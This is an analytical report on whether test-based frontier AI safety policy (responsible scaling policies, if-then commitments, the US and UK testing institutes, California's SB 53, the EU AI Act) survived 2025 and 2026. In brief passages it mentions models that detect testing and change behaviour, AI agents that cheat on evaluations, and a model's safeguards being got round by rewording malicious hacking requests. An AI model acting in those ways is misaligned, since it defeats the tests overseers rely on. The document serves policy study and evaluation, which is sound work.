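# Did the evaluation-centered AI safety policy program survive 2025?

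## What the program was before 2025

In 2023 and 2024, governments and AI companies built a safety policy around testing. They would test whether a new AI model could do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and compare the result with a limit that the developer or a regulator had chosen beforehand. If a model reached the limit, its training or release would wait until stronger safeguards were ready. The policy applied to frontier models, the general-purpose models that were among the most capable of their time. The term "evaluation-centered program" covers the company policies, government testing institutes, international summit promises and some legislation that relied on those tests.

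US politics turned against much of this program in 2025, and people who follow the subject disagree about what remained. Some think the program continued under new names. Others think it kept the tests but lost any power to bind companies. A third group thinks the binding parts moved to the European Union and US states. To judge between these views, readers need some idea of what the program's designers intended and how much of it they had achieved by 19 January 2025, the last full day of Joe Biden's presidency.

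### Who wanted it

Most of the designers thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some would have preferred a halt. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced systems soon and on roughly the current path. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of the AI company Anthropic.

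Karnofsky worried that campaigning for a halt might produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or a ban might cover large training runs but not chips and algorithms, so that progress would jump once the ban ended. A promise to stop under stated conditions seemed easier to agree on. People who think the danger is decades away can accept it because it would require little beyond running tests for now, and people who think the danger is close can accept it because the safeguards would soon be required. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, made the same case to both groups in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

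In October 2023, Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the thinking behind METR's proposal, guessed in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good policy of this kind, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He also granted that a private company running a 1% risk of human extinction would hardly deserve the word "responsible". He thought a global, enforced pause that covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but that it had major downsides and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

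Critics on both sides objected to the compromise. One, replying to Christiano's post, called it regulatory capture and said companies would invent their own risk framework, lobby governments to adopt it, and go on scaling. Another, replying to Karnofsky's, compared the underlying worry to an asteroid warning from someone with no telescope sighting. The charge of capture is harder to answer, because companies did write the first drafts and the plan works only if governments later demand more than the companies offered. METR, one of the designers, wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It edited that passage a month after publication because readers feared it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation.

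Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that its policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, that rivals would copy the policy, and that evidence from the tests would help persuade governments to act. In October 2023, the British government issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling", which Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, in *Responsible Scaling*, used to assess Anthropic's policy. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other senior scientists recommended conditional commitments of this kind in *Science* in 2024.

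### From a research agenda to a promise

The first full statement of the idea was *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published in May 2023 by 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a few nonprofits. It addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and proposed two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause such harm. The paper listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to spread copies of itself. Alignment evaluations test whether the model would be inclined to use its capabilities this way. The paper proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

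Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test smaller models to forecast what a larger one might do, then repeat the tests at intervals while training the larger model. They argued that sufficiently worrying results should lead a developer to delay a training run or pause one already under way. They also wanted governments to mandate outside audits of highly capable models, and raised the possibility that a regulator or auditor might have to approve a risky training run in advance.

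Policies mostly adopted capability tests. Shevlane and colleagues had predicted that alignment evaluations would be harder to build, because a model can behave well in every test and badly in a situation no tester thought of. A model might even detect that it was being tested and change its behavior.

METR turned the research agenda into a policy that companies could adopt. It defined a responsible scaling policy (RSP) as one that specifies the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to state its limits, the protections it relied on, how the company would test its models, how it would respond if a model exceeded the limits, and how outsiders could check that the company was complying. Another 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done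 right*, summarized the idea as "evaluation-gated scaling". Anthropic had published the first such policy a week before METR's post, committing to pause if its models outpaced its safety procedures.

Karnofsky then generalized the scheme beyond companies, into a rule that anyone could adopt, including a legislature. His paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, states that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

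The paper also gives a rough timetable. Voluntary commitments would spread over the next one to two years, followed by formal industry standards and outside audits. Regulation could come once the methods had proved practical, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", or about the end of 2026, since the paper dates from September 2024. The program's proponents meant the voluntary stage to be temporary, so a program still relying on company promises in late 2026 would have fallen short of their own standard, however many tests it had produced.

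### How a test becomes a decision

The mechanism has five steps:

1. Write down a threat model, which says who might do harm, with what resources, and what the AI would add.
2. Run capability evaluations that bear on that threat.
3. Compare the results with the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire.
4. Check whether the safeguards that go with that threshold exist and work.
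5. If they do not, hold back release, and where necessary further training, until they do.

Here is an illustration. The threat model and the threshold come from Karnofsky's Carnegie paper; the company and all the scores are invented.

An AI company sets its threshold at a model whose advice would give a person with a college education, $50,000, six months and no specialist training more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so the company starts with an inexpensive test of 200 written questions about laboratory problems. Working biologists average 60%, the company's last model scored 35%, and its new model scores 72%. The company stopped testing the last model after this step because a model that can't answer the questions could hardly stand in for an expert.

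That score is only weak evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, because answering questions is much easier than coaching a novice through months of bench work. A low score would have been good evidence of safety, but after a high one the company pays for a slower test. Forty novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the hardest laboratory steps, half with the model and half with only a search engine. Eight of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 without it. If the model made no difference, its group would still lead by at least that much about one time in thirteen by chance.

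The result is inconclusive, so the wording of the policy now matters more than the data. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, which requires safeguards once tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, before anyone can show that it has passed it. The invented company follows that rule and checks its safeguards. Its security staff judge that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model), so development can continue. But a red team, a group that attacks the safeguards to test them, finds a way to talk the model into giving the forbidden advice, so the company delays the release. Engineers add a filter, the red team tries again and fails, and the company puts the model on sale five weeks late. If the weights had been easy to steal, Karnofsky's version of the rule would have barred the company from even storing the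 model until it had fixed the problem.

Real cases have been at least as unclear. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It said it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests were not enough to show the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

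Tests can also miss capabilities a model already has. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Tests run before that discovery would have underestimated what the model could do.

If a careful company stopped at step five, a careless competitor that had never signed up might overtake it. Both METR and Karnofsky accepted that a voluntary policy could contain an escape clause for this situation. METR said that a developer using the clause should first have exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation, and should tell its staff, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe. The clause makes the policy easier to sign, but it also makes a voluntary pause depend on what rivals do.

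### The six functions, and what existed in January 2025

The mechanism needs six functions to work outside a single company. Capacity means staff and money for the testers, and access means they can use the models, preferably before release. Testing is the evaluation itself, and publication makes the results available to outsiders. A government can have these four and still be unable to stop training or a release. The other two are enforcement, which means an outside body can penalize a company, and a scaling condition, which is a rule that training or release stops or waits when the required safeguards are missing.

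The United States and the United Kingdom both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put the UK institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the US institute's at $10 million, with about a dozen staff, and noted that neither had regulatory powers. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave a higher UK figure, about £50 million a year. It identified the European Union's AI Office as the only member of the international network of institutes with a regulatory role.

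Developers gave access to their models voluntarily. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute, which was part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

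The best example of the institutes' work is the joint US and UK test of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. In one part, the US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best older model tested. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release on 5 December and published them on 18 December, except for the UK institute's biology results. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warns against taking the results as a sign that the model is "safe or appropriate for release". The testing had no formal connection to the decision to release the model.

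The scaling conditions were in the companies' own policies and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The meaning of those commitments was still unsettled in January 2025, when the paper *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* examined what a promise to assess risks during training obliged a company to disclose.

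The table shows the position on 19 January 2025.

| Function | Law | Voluntary, or at a government's discretion | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | EU AI Office (€46.5 million to set up) | UK institute; US institute | An act of Congress to put the US institute on a statutory footing |
| Access | EU powers to demand access, not due until August 2026 | US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; UK access by arrangement with companies | Mandatory outside audits |
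| Testing | US Executive Order 14110: developers of the largest models must report safety-test results to the government | Joint US–UK tests; companies' own tests | A minimum period for testing before release |
| Publication | No duty yet in force | Institutes' reports; Seoul promise of public transparency | Wider disclosure before and during training |
| Enforcement | EU AI Act: duties on general-purpose models from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | None | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024 |
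| Scaling condition | None | Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Seoul commitments | SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

The law column has few entries, and the main American one was an executive order, which the next president could cancel. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that he would consider a pause bad if it rested on executive orders that the other party was likely to overturn. Companies saw the same weakness, at least as it affected the institute. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signers of a letter that, according to CSIS, asked Congress to authorize the US institute before the end of the year, but Congress did not do so.

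### The turn of early 2025

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, but this did not abolish the US institute, as Fortune (2025) reported. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February, when the new administration's plans for it were still unclear, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Reports emerged later that month that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the third summit in a series Britain had begun in 2023. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and made safety one of five planned topics. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and the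 United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration, which some sixty other countries and international bodies supported. On 14 February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

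## Three verdicts and the evidence each rests on

People who followed the events of 2025 and 2026 reached three different verdicts, which this report calls continuity, loss and relocation. They disagree less about what happened than about which of the six functions were essential to the program.

### Continuity: the same work under a new name

The officials who renamed the British institute were the first to hold this view. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name "better reflects" a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that security had been the focus from the start, as UKAuthority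 reported.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, warned in Fortune (2025) that the narrower approach could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. He had bias, discrimination and privacy in mind, and Kyle's department confirmed that the AI Security Institute would drop bias. But the evaluation-centered program was mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so his complaint weakens the continuity view less than it first appears to.

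In the United States, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that would leave the institute with largely the same responsibilities. When the renaming became official in June, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the institute's main role "more or less the same". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick implied a larger change, promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

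On 4 June, Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard, thought the announcement confirmed a commitment to standards while moving the emphasis to secure innovation. By 3 July, in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, he and his co-authors saw a deeper shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). Both readings relied heavily on official wording.

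There was more evidence for the continuity view in 2026. In May the US institute announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Much of the urgency came from Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman the administration had done "a 180".

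In June, Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* had already described him as "quietly reviving a Biden-era idea his own officials once mocked". In *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*, Masnick (2026) dislikes the new version but calls it more or less Biden's 2023 plan, with the details now secret.

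Capacity is the weakest of the three functions that matter here, behind access and testing. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the US institute had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. The institute had also stopped publishing its research. If publication is essential, there is already reason to doubt that the American program continued intact.

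### Loss: tests that no longer trigger anything

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gave the bluntest verdict in April 2026: "The experiment is over." Anthropic had just dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Mowshowitz argued that the point of funding testing groups such as METR had been that evaluations "could constitute the if that triggers a then". If nothing follows from a bad result, even 40 evaluations may provide useful information but don't commit anyone to act.

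Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, made a similar complaint about Trump's June order. He objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", and that the order didn't make clear what would happen once a test found a threat, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order also rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out. Only a month earlier, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had talked about releasing models after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

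Supporters of the administration's approach describe it in much the same way. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thought a voluntary pact between the White House and leading AI companies was in many ways a positive step, and he too called it a path to self-regulation. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, saw a greater loss and argued that the administration had gutted the agencies that would now have to do the testing.

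Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 if-then paper, later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. By Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, though colleagues say he never regarded the old policy as ironclad. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, considers the new policy better but felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original.

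Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, moved the other way in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They started out rather negative about the revision and warmed to it because Anthropic added public risk reports and was honest about what it would do. But they agree with Mowshowitz that the revision removed a constraint, and they still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

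On the loss view, enforcement and the scaling condition are essential. Mowshowitz has said that an extended pause that made Anthropic give up something important would prove him wrong about the company. A regulator holding back a release because of a test result would count against the broader view. The closest case so far is a federal export-control directive of June 2026, which blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The directive shows that the federal government can restrict a model when it wants to, but an improvised restriction on foreigners falls far short of a rule that makes every release wait for safeguards.

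### Relocation: Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in September 2025, he offered it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The think tank Brookings described the law as "an attempt to convert years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) also used the word "blueprint" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Singer as lead writer, lists similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

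CSIS made the broadest case, comparing nine frameworks that included six state bills, the EU's code of practice and the promises companies made in Seoul. Under all nine, developers would write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. CSIS called this an emerging consensus that had formed despite the change of politics in Washington.

The same comparison shows that modest bills mirroring existing company practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills. Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation but removed it from the final versions, while Illinois kept it.

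"Moved" also doesn't quite fit Europe, where the AI Act and its timetable were in place before Trump returned to office. It fits the states better, because most of their bills use the computing threshold from the Biden order that Trump revoked.

The relocation verdict depends most on evidence of enforcement, and then on evidence of publication. In its favor, LawAI, a legal research group, reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed an incident to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. LawAI adds that the reporting duty has important gaps. One disclosure is also weak evidence of enforcement, since a company may report an incident for its own reasons.

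### Which verdicts can be true together

| View | Functions it treats as essential | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Capacity, access, testing | Developers routinely release major models that government testers had no chance to examine, or the institutes lack the staff to test what they receive |
| Loss | Enforcement, scaling condition | A developer or regulator holds back training or release, at real cost, because a test showed that safeguards were missing |
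| Relocation | Enforcement, publication | EU and state authorities leave serious breaches unpunished, or Congress overrides the state laws and the EU does not enforce its own |

Continuity and loss can both be true, because a government institute could test every important model before release while no one had a duty to act on the results. Loss and relocation can also both be true, if binding force was lost only in Washington and in the companies' own promises. They conflict only if someone claims that binding force has disappeared everywhere. Checking that claim means finding out whether any law in Europe or the US states prevents a company from releasing a model until safeguards are in place, or whether a company can release any model as long as it files the right documents.

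### Was there anything to lose?

One problem with the loss view is that very little of the American program was ever compulsory. Apart from the reporting duty in Biden's order, it consisted mostly of agreements and promises.

Even Anthropic's promise allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund point out that the first version, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the 2026 revision was a U-turn. Thomas wrote that the early versions contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through".

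Other people remember a much firmer promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had once scolded a critic for overlooking pause conditions that he called "very clear". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, accused the company of using the promise to recruit staff and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting, and regretted his own part in making it sound ironclad. He disputed the charge about regulation, because he thought the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

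Both sides of that exchange assume that an unenforceable promise can change what other people do, which begins to answer the baseline objection. Williams and Freund argue that the pause promise raised the reputational risk of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because a breach would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. Mowshowitz says the anger was what enforced the promise. Anthropic faced that anger in 2026 and changed its policy anyway, so the constraint was probably real but not very strong.

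A pending rule can have a similar effect. A company that expects compulsory testing in two years has a reason to build the tests now, and less reason to fear that restraint will lose it the market to a careless rival. Sam Bowman of Anthropic explained the revision as a response to an environment "less promising than we'd expected for policy and coordination". If he is right, the prospect of regulation had been helping to sustain the voluntary promise. Bowman has an interest in that explanation, and competition alone might have led to the same revision. Still, his account is some evidence that the events of 2025 removed a constraint that was not written in any statute.

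How much that matters depends on how often voluntary rules become binding. Liu (2026) compares two American cases in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. Federal auditors built it into their reviews in 2016, and a 2017 order required agencies to adopt it or risk their technology budgets. Several states later gave companies that followed such standards a defense against lawsuits over data breaches. The Obama administration's 2012 privacy principles were also voluntary, but no one in Congress sponsored a 2015 draft bill to make them enforceable.

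Liu thinks the difference was leverage. The government controlled its agencies' budgets and its contractors' terms, but it had no similar control over Facebook or Google. AI developers want federal contracts, so Liu expects their case to be more like the cybersecurity one. The analogy is limited because the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most private infrastructure companies. The government can use its purchasing power to push a developer to take part in testing, but that would be a weak tool for stopping a release worth far more than the contract.

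The size of the loss therefore depends on the baseline. Washington gave up one reporting duty that was law in January 2025, and it also gave up the step from promises to regulation that the designers hoped to have by the end of 2026.

### Did disclosure replace evaluation?

Some critics of the relocation view accept that the new state laws bind companies but deny that those laws require what the old program did. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that SB 53 makes companies describe their safety work without making them prove that it works. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or prescribe any test. It also lets a company release a model that has failed the company's own evaluation, whereas SB 1047 would have barred some releases.

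ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law "lacks verification". ARI, an advocacy group, grants that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It also quotes Newsom's assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Defenders of the law don't really deny the substitution. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, stepped back from direct mandates and hoped transparency would achieve similar goals, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Ziosi presents this as sensible because regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. On this account, SB 53 should be only a first step. Disclosure produces evidence for stricter rules later, and government bodies can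 meanwhile check what companies claim.

A disclosure law could carry a scaling condition in one way. If the law holds companies to their published frameworks, it could make it illegal for a company to break a promise to hold back a release. But the company decides what to promise, so the law's strength depends heavily on a document written by the company it regulates. Anthropic has already taken a pause commitment out of its policy, and it now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note.

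California makes developers publish their own account and leaves the testing to them. Washington's testers can examine unreleased models, but the public doesn't see the framework for the reviews or, lately, the results. An outsider would struggle in either place to check a company's account against an independent test.

Compulsory outside evaluation would partly close that gap. Illinois has adopted it, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits. Such requirements would weaken the claim that disclosure has replaced evaluation, but they would not by themselves restore the scaling condition, because a law can require an audit and still let the company release a model that does badly in it.

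## The US testing institute under three names

The continuity view depends heavily on one small office in the US Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. Under all three names it has been part of NIST, the department's standards agency, and its staff have kept testing AI models. There have been much bigger changes in what they are supposed to look for, who leads them and what they can tell the public.

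### Two new names, one new mission

The Biden administration meant the original institute to be the government's center for AI safety research, testing and standards, and created it amid growing concern about catastrophic risks, according to the EA Crux Project, an online reference work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the renamed center a different brief. Its mission statement, which Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* preserves as it stood in March 2026, contains six duties:

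- write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
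- develop test methods with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensure US dominance of international standards.

Tests for catastrophic misuse survived. The center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But the word "safety" is gone from both its name and its duties, and none of the duties mentions an AI system escaping human control. The alignment evaluations proposed in 2023 were supposed to detect whether a model would act against its makers. In mid-2025 that was much harder to demonstrate than a model's ability to find software flaws, so the word "demonstrable" may be the important one. "Such as" leaves some room for alignment evaluations, so this is a change of emphasis rather than a ban.

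The center's international role changed too. Axios reported in May 2025 that an early draft of the announcement still had the center engaging with other countries, although the institute had played no part in that year's Paris summit. In the final version, the center's main international task is to protect American technology from other countries' rules.

Lutnick was still interested in whether models were safe. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes his remarks of 27 May 2025, in which he imagined people wanting somewhere to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added, "we're not going to regulate it".

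MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for ARI, welcomed the first renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. A year later, The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* called the change "more than cosmetic" because dropping "safety" from the name signalled a preference for light regulation. MacKenzie's account is more accurate about the testing, but The Next Web's is more accurate about its purpose.

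The second renaming changed much less. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and federal agencies began replacing "AI" with the president's preferred term. NASA's web page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024; updated November 2026) mentions that the agency is rewording its own communications. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

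Loss of control disappeared more completely from the center's official duties than from its staff's work. The staff have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST lists new guidance from the center on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. Those subjects have more to do with loss of control than with a terrorist's use of a chatbot.

### What the companies agreed to

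The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the Biden administration. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy. MeriTalk identifies these partnerships as the 2024 agreements, and a spokesperson told Axios that they were "ongoing". NIST did not say which terms had changed. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI raised the number of companies from two to five.

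These agreements let government testers examine a model before and after its public release. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none. This is useful because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the testing can happen in classified settings.

NIST describes no requirement that companies submit every model, wait for the results, or fix what the testers find. It expects information sharing to drive "voluntary product improvements". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quotes an executive of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, who praised the center as the right place to bring companies together "on a voluntary basis". The companies have good reason to like this arrangement, since it gives them expert testing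 with little risk of delaying their releases.

The classified work may also reduce the center's role. Under its mission statement, the center leads only unclassified evaluations, and in June 2026 Executive Order 14409 assigned the lead on cyber tests to the National Security Agency.

The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week. On 11 May the page showed only the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that the department had given no explanation. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that testing of frontier models was continuing.

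The center does have one indirect source of leverage. It has agreed with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. A model that did badly might lose a government customer, but its developer could still sell it to everyone else.

### What the institute has tested

The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not break the total down by company or by whether testing came before or after release. The total is good evidence that the work continued, but it can't show whether government testers could examine every major model before the public did, which is the harder test of the continuity view.

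Outsiders know most about the earliest tests of American models. The joint US–UK tests of late 2024, including the one on OpenAI's o1, ended in published reports. In 2025 the work with American developers shifted towards finding flaws in their products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

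Since then, the center's most detailed public work has been on Chinese models. The first big study, in September 2025, compared three models from the company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and also warned about censorship. In April 2026, the center tested a successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was the most capable Chinese model the center had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

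To compare models across many tests, the center uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to score people who have answered different questions. It estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is from the models' successes and failures. On the center's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises an even chance to about 91%. The center then plots the scores against release dates to estimate how far one country's models are behind another's.

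The fullest recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. The center's staff ran it on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. For the capability tests, they used American models with the outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off to measure the most those models could do. The table gives some of the scores, rounded to whole percentages.

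| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic Mythos Preview | Anthropic Opus 4.8 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults; public) | 75 | 90 | 87 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91 | 93 | 91 | 96 |
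| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

GLM-5.2 is close to the best American models in science and mathematics, but those tests are now too easy to distinguish these models. It does much worse on ExploitBench and PortBench. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The center agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that developers could not have trained on. This discrepancy is a good reason for government testers to write their own questions.

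Overall, the center rated GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack without the malicious wording. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model in any case.

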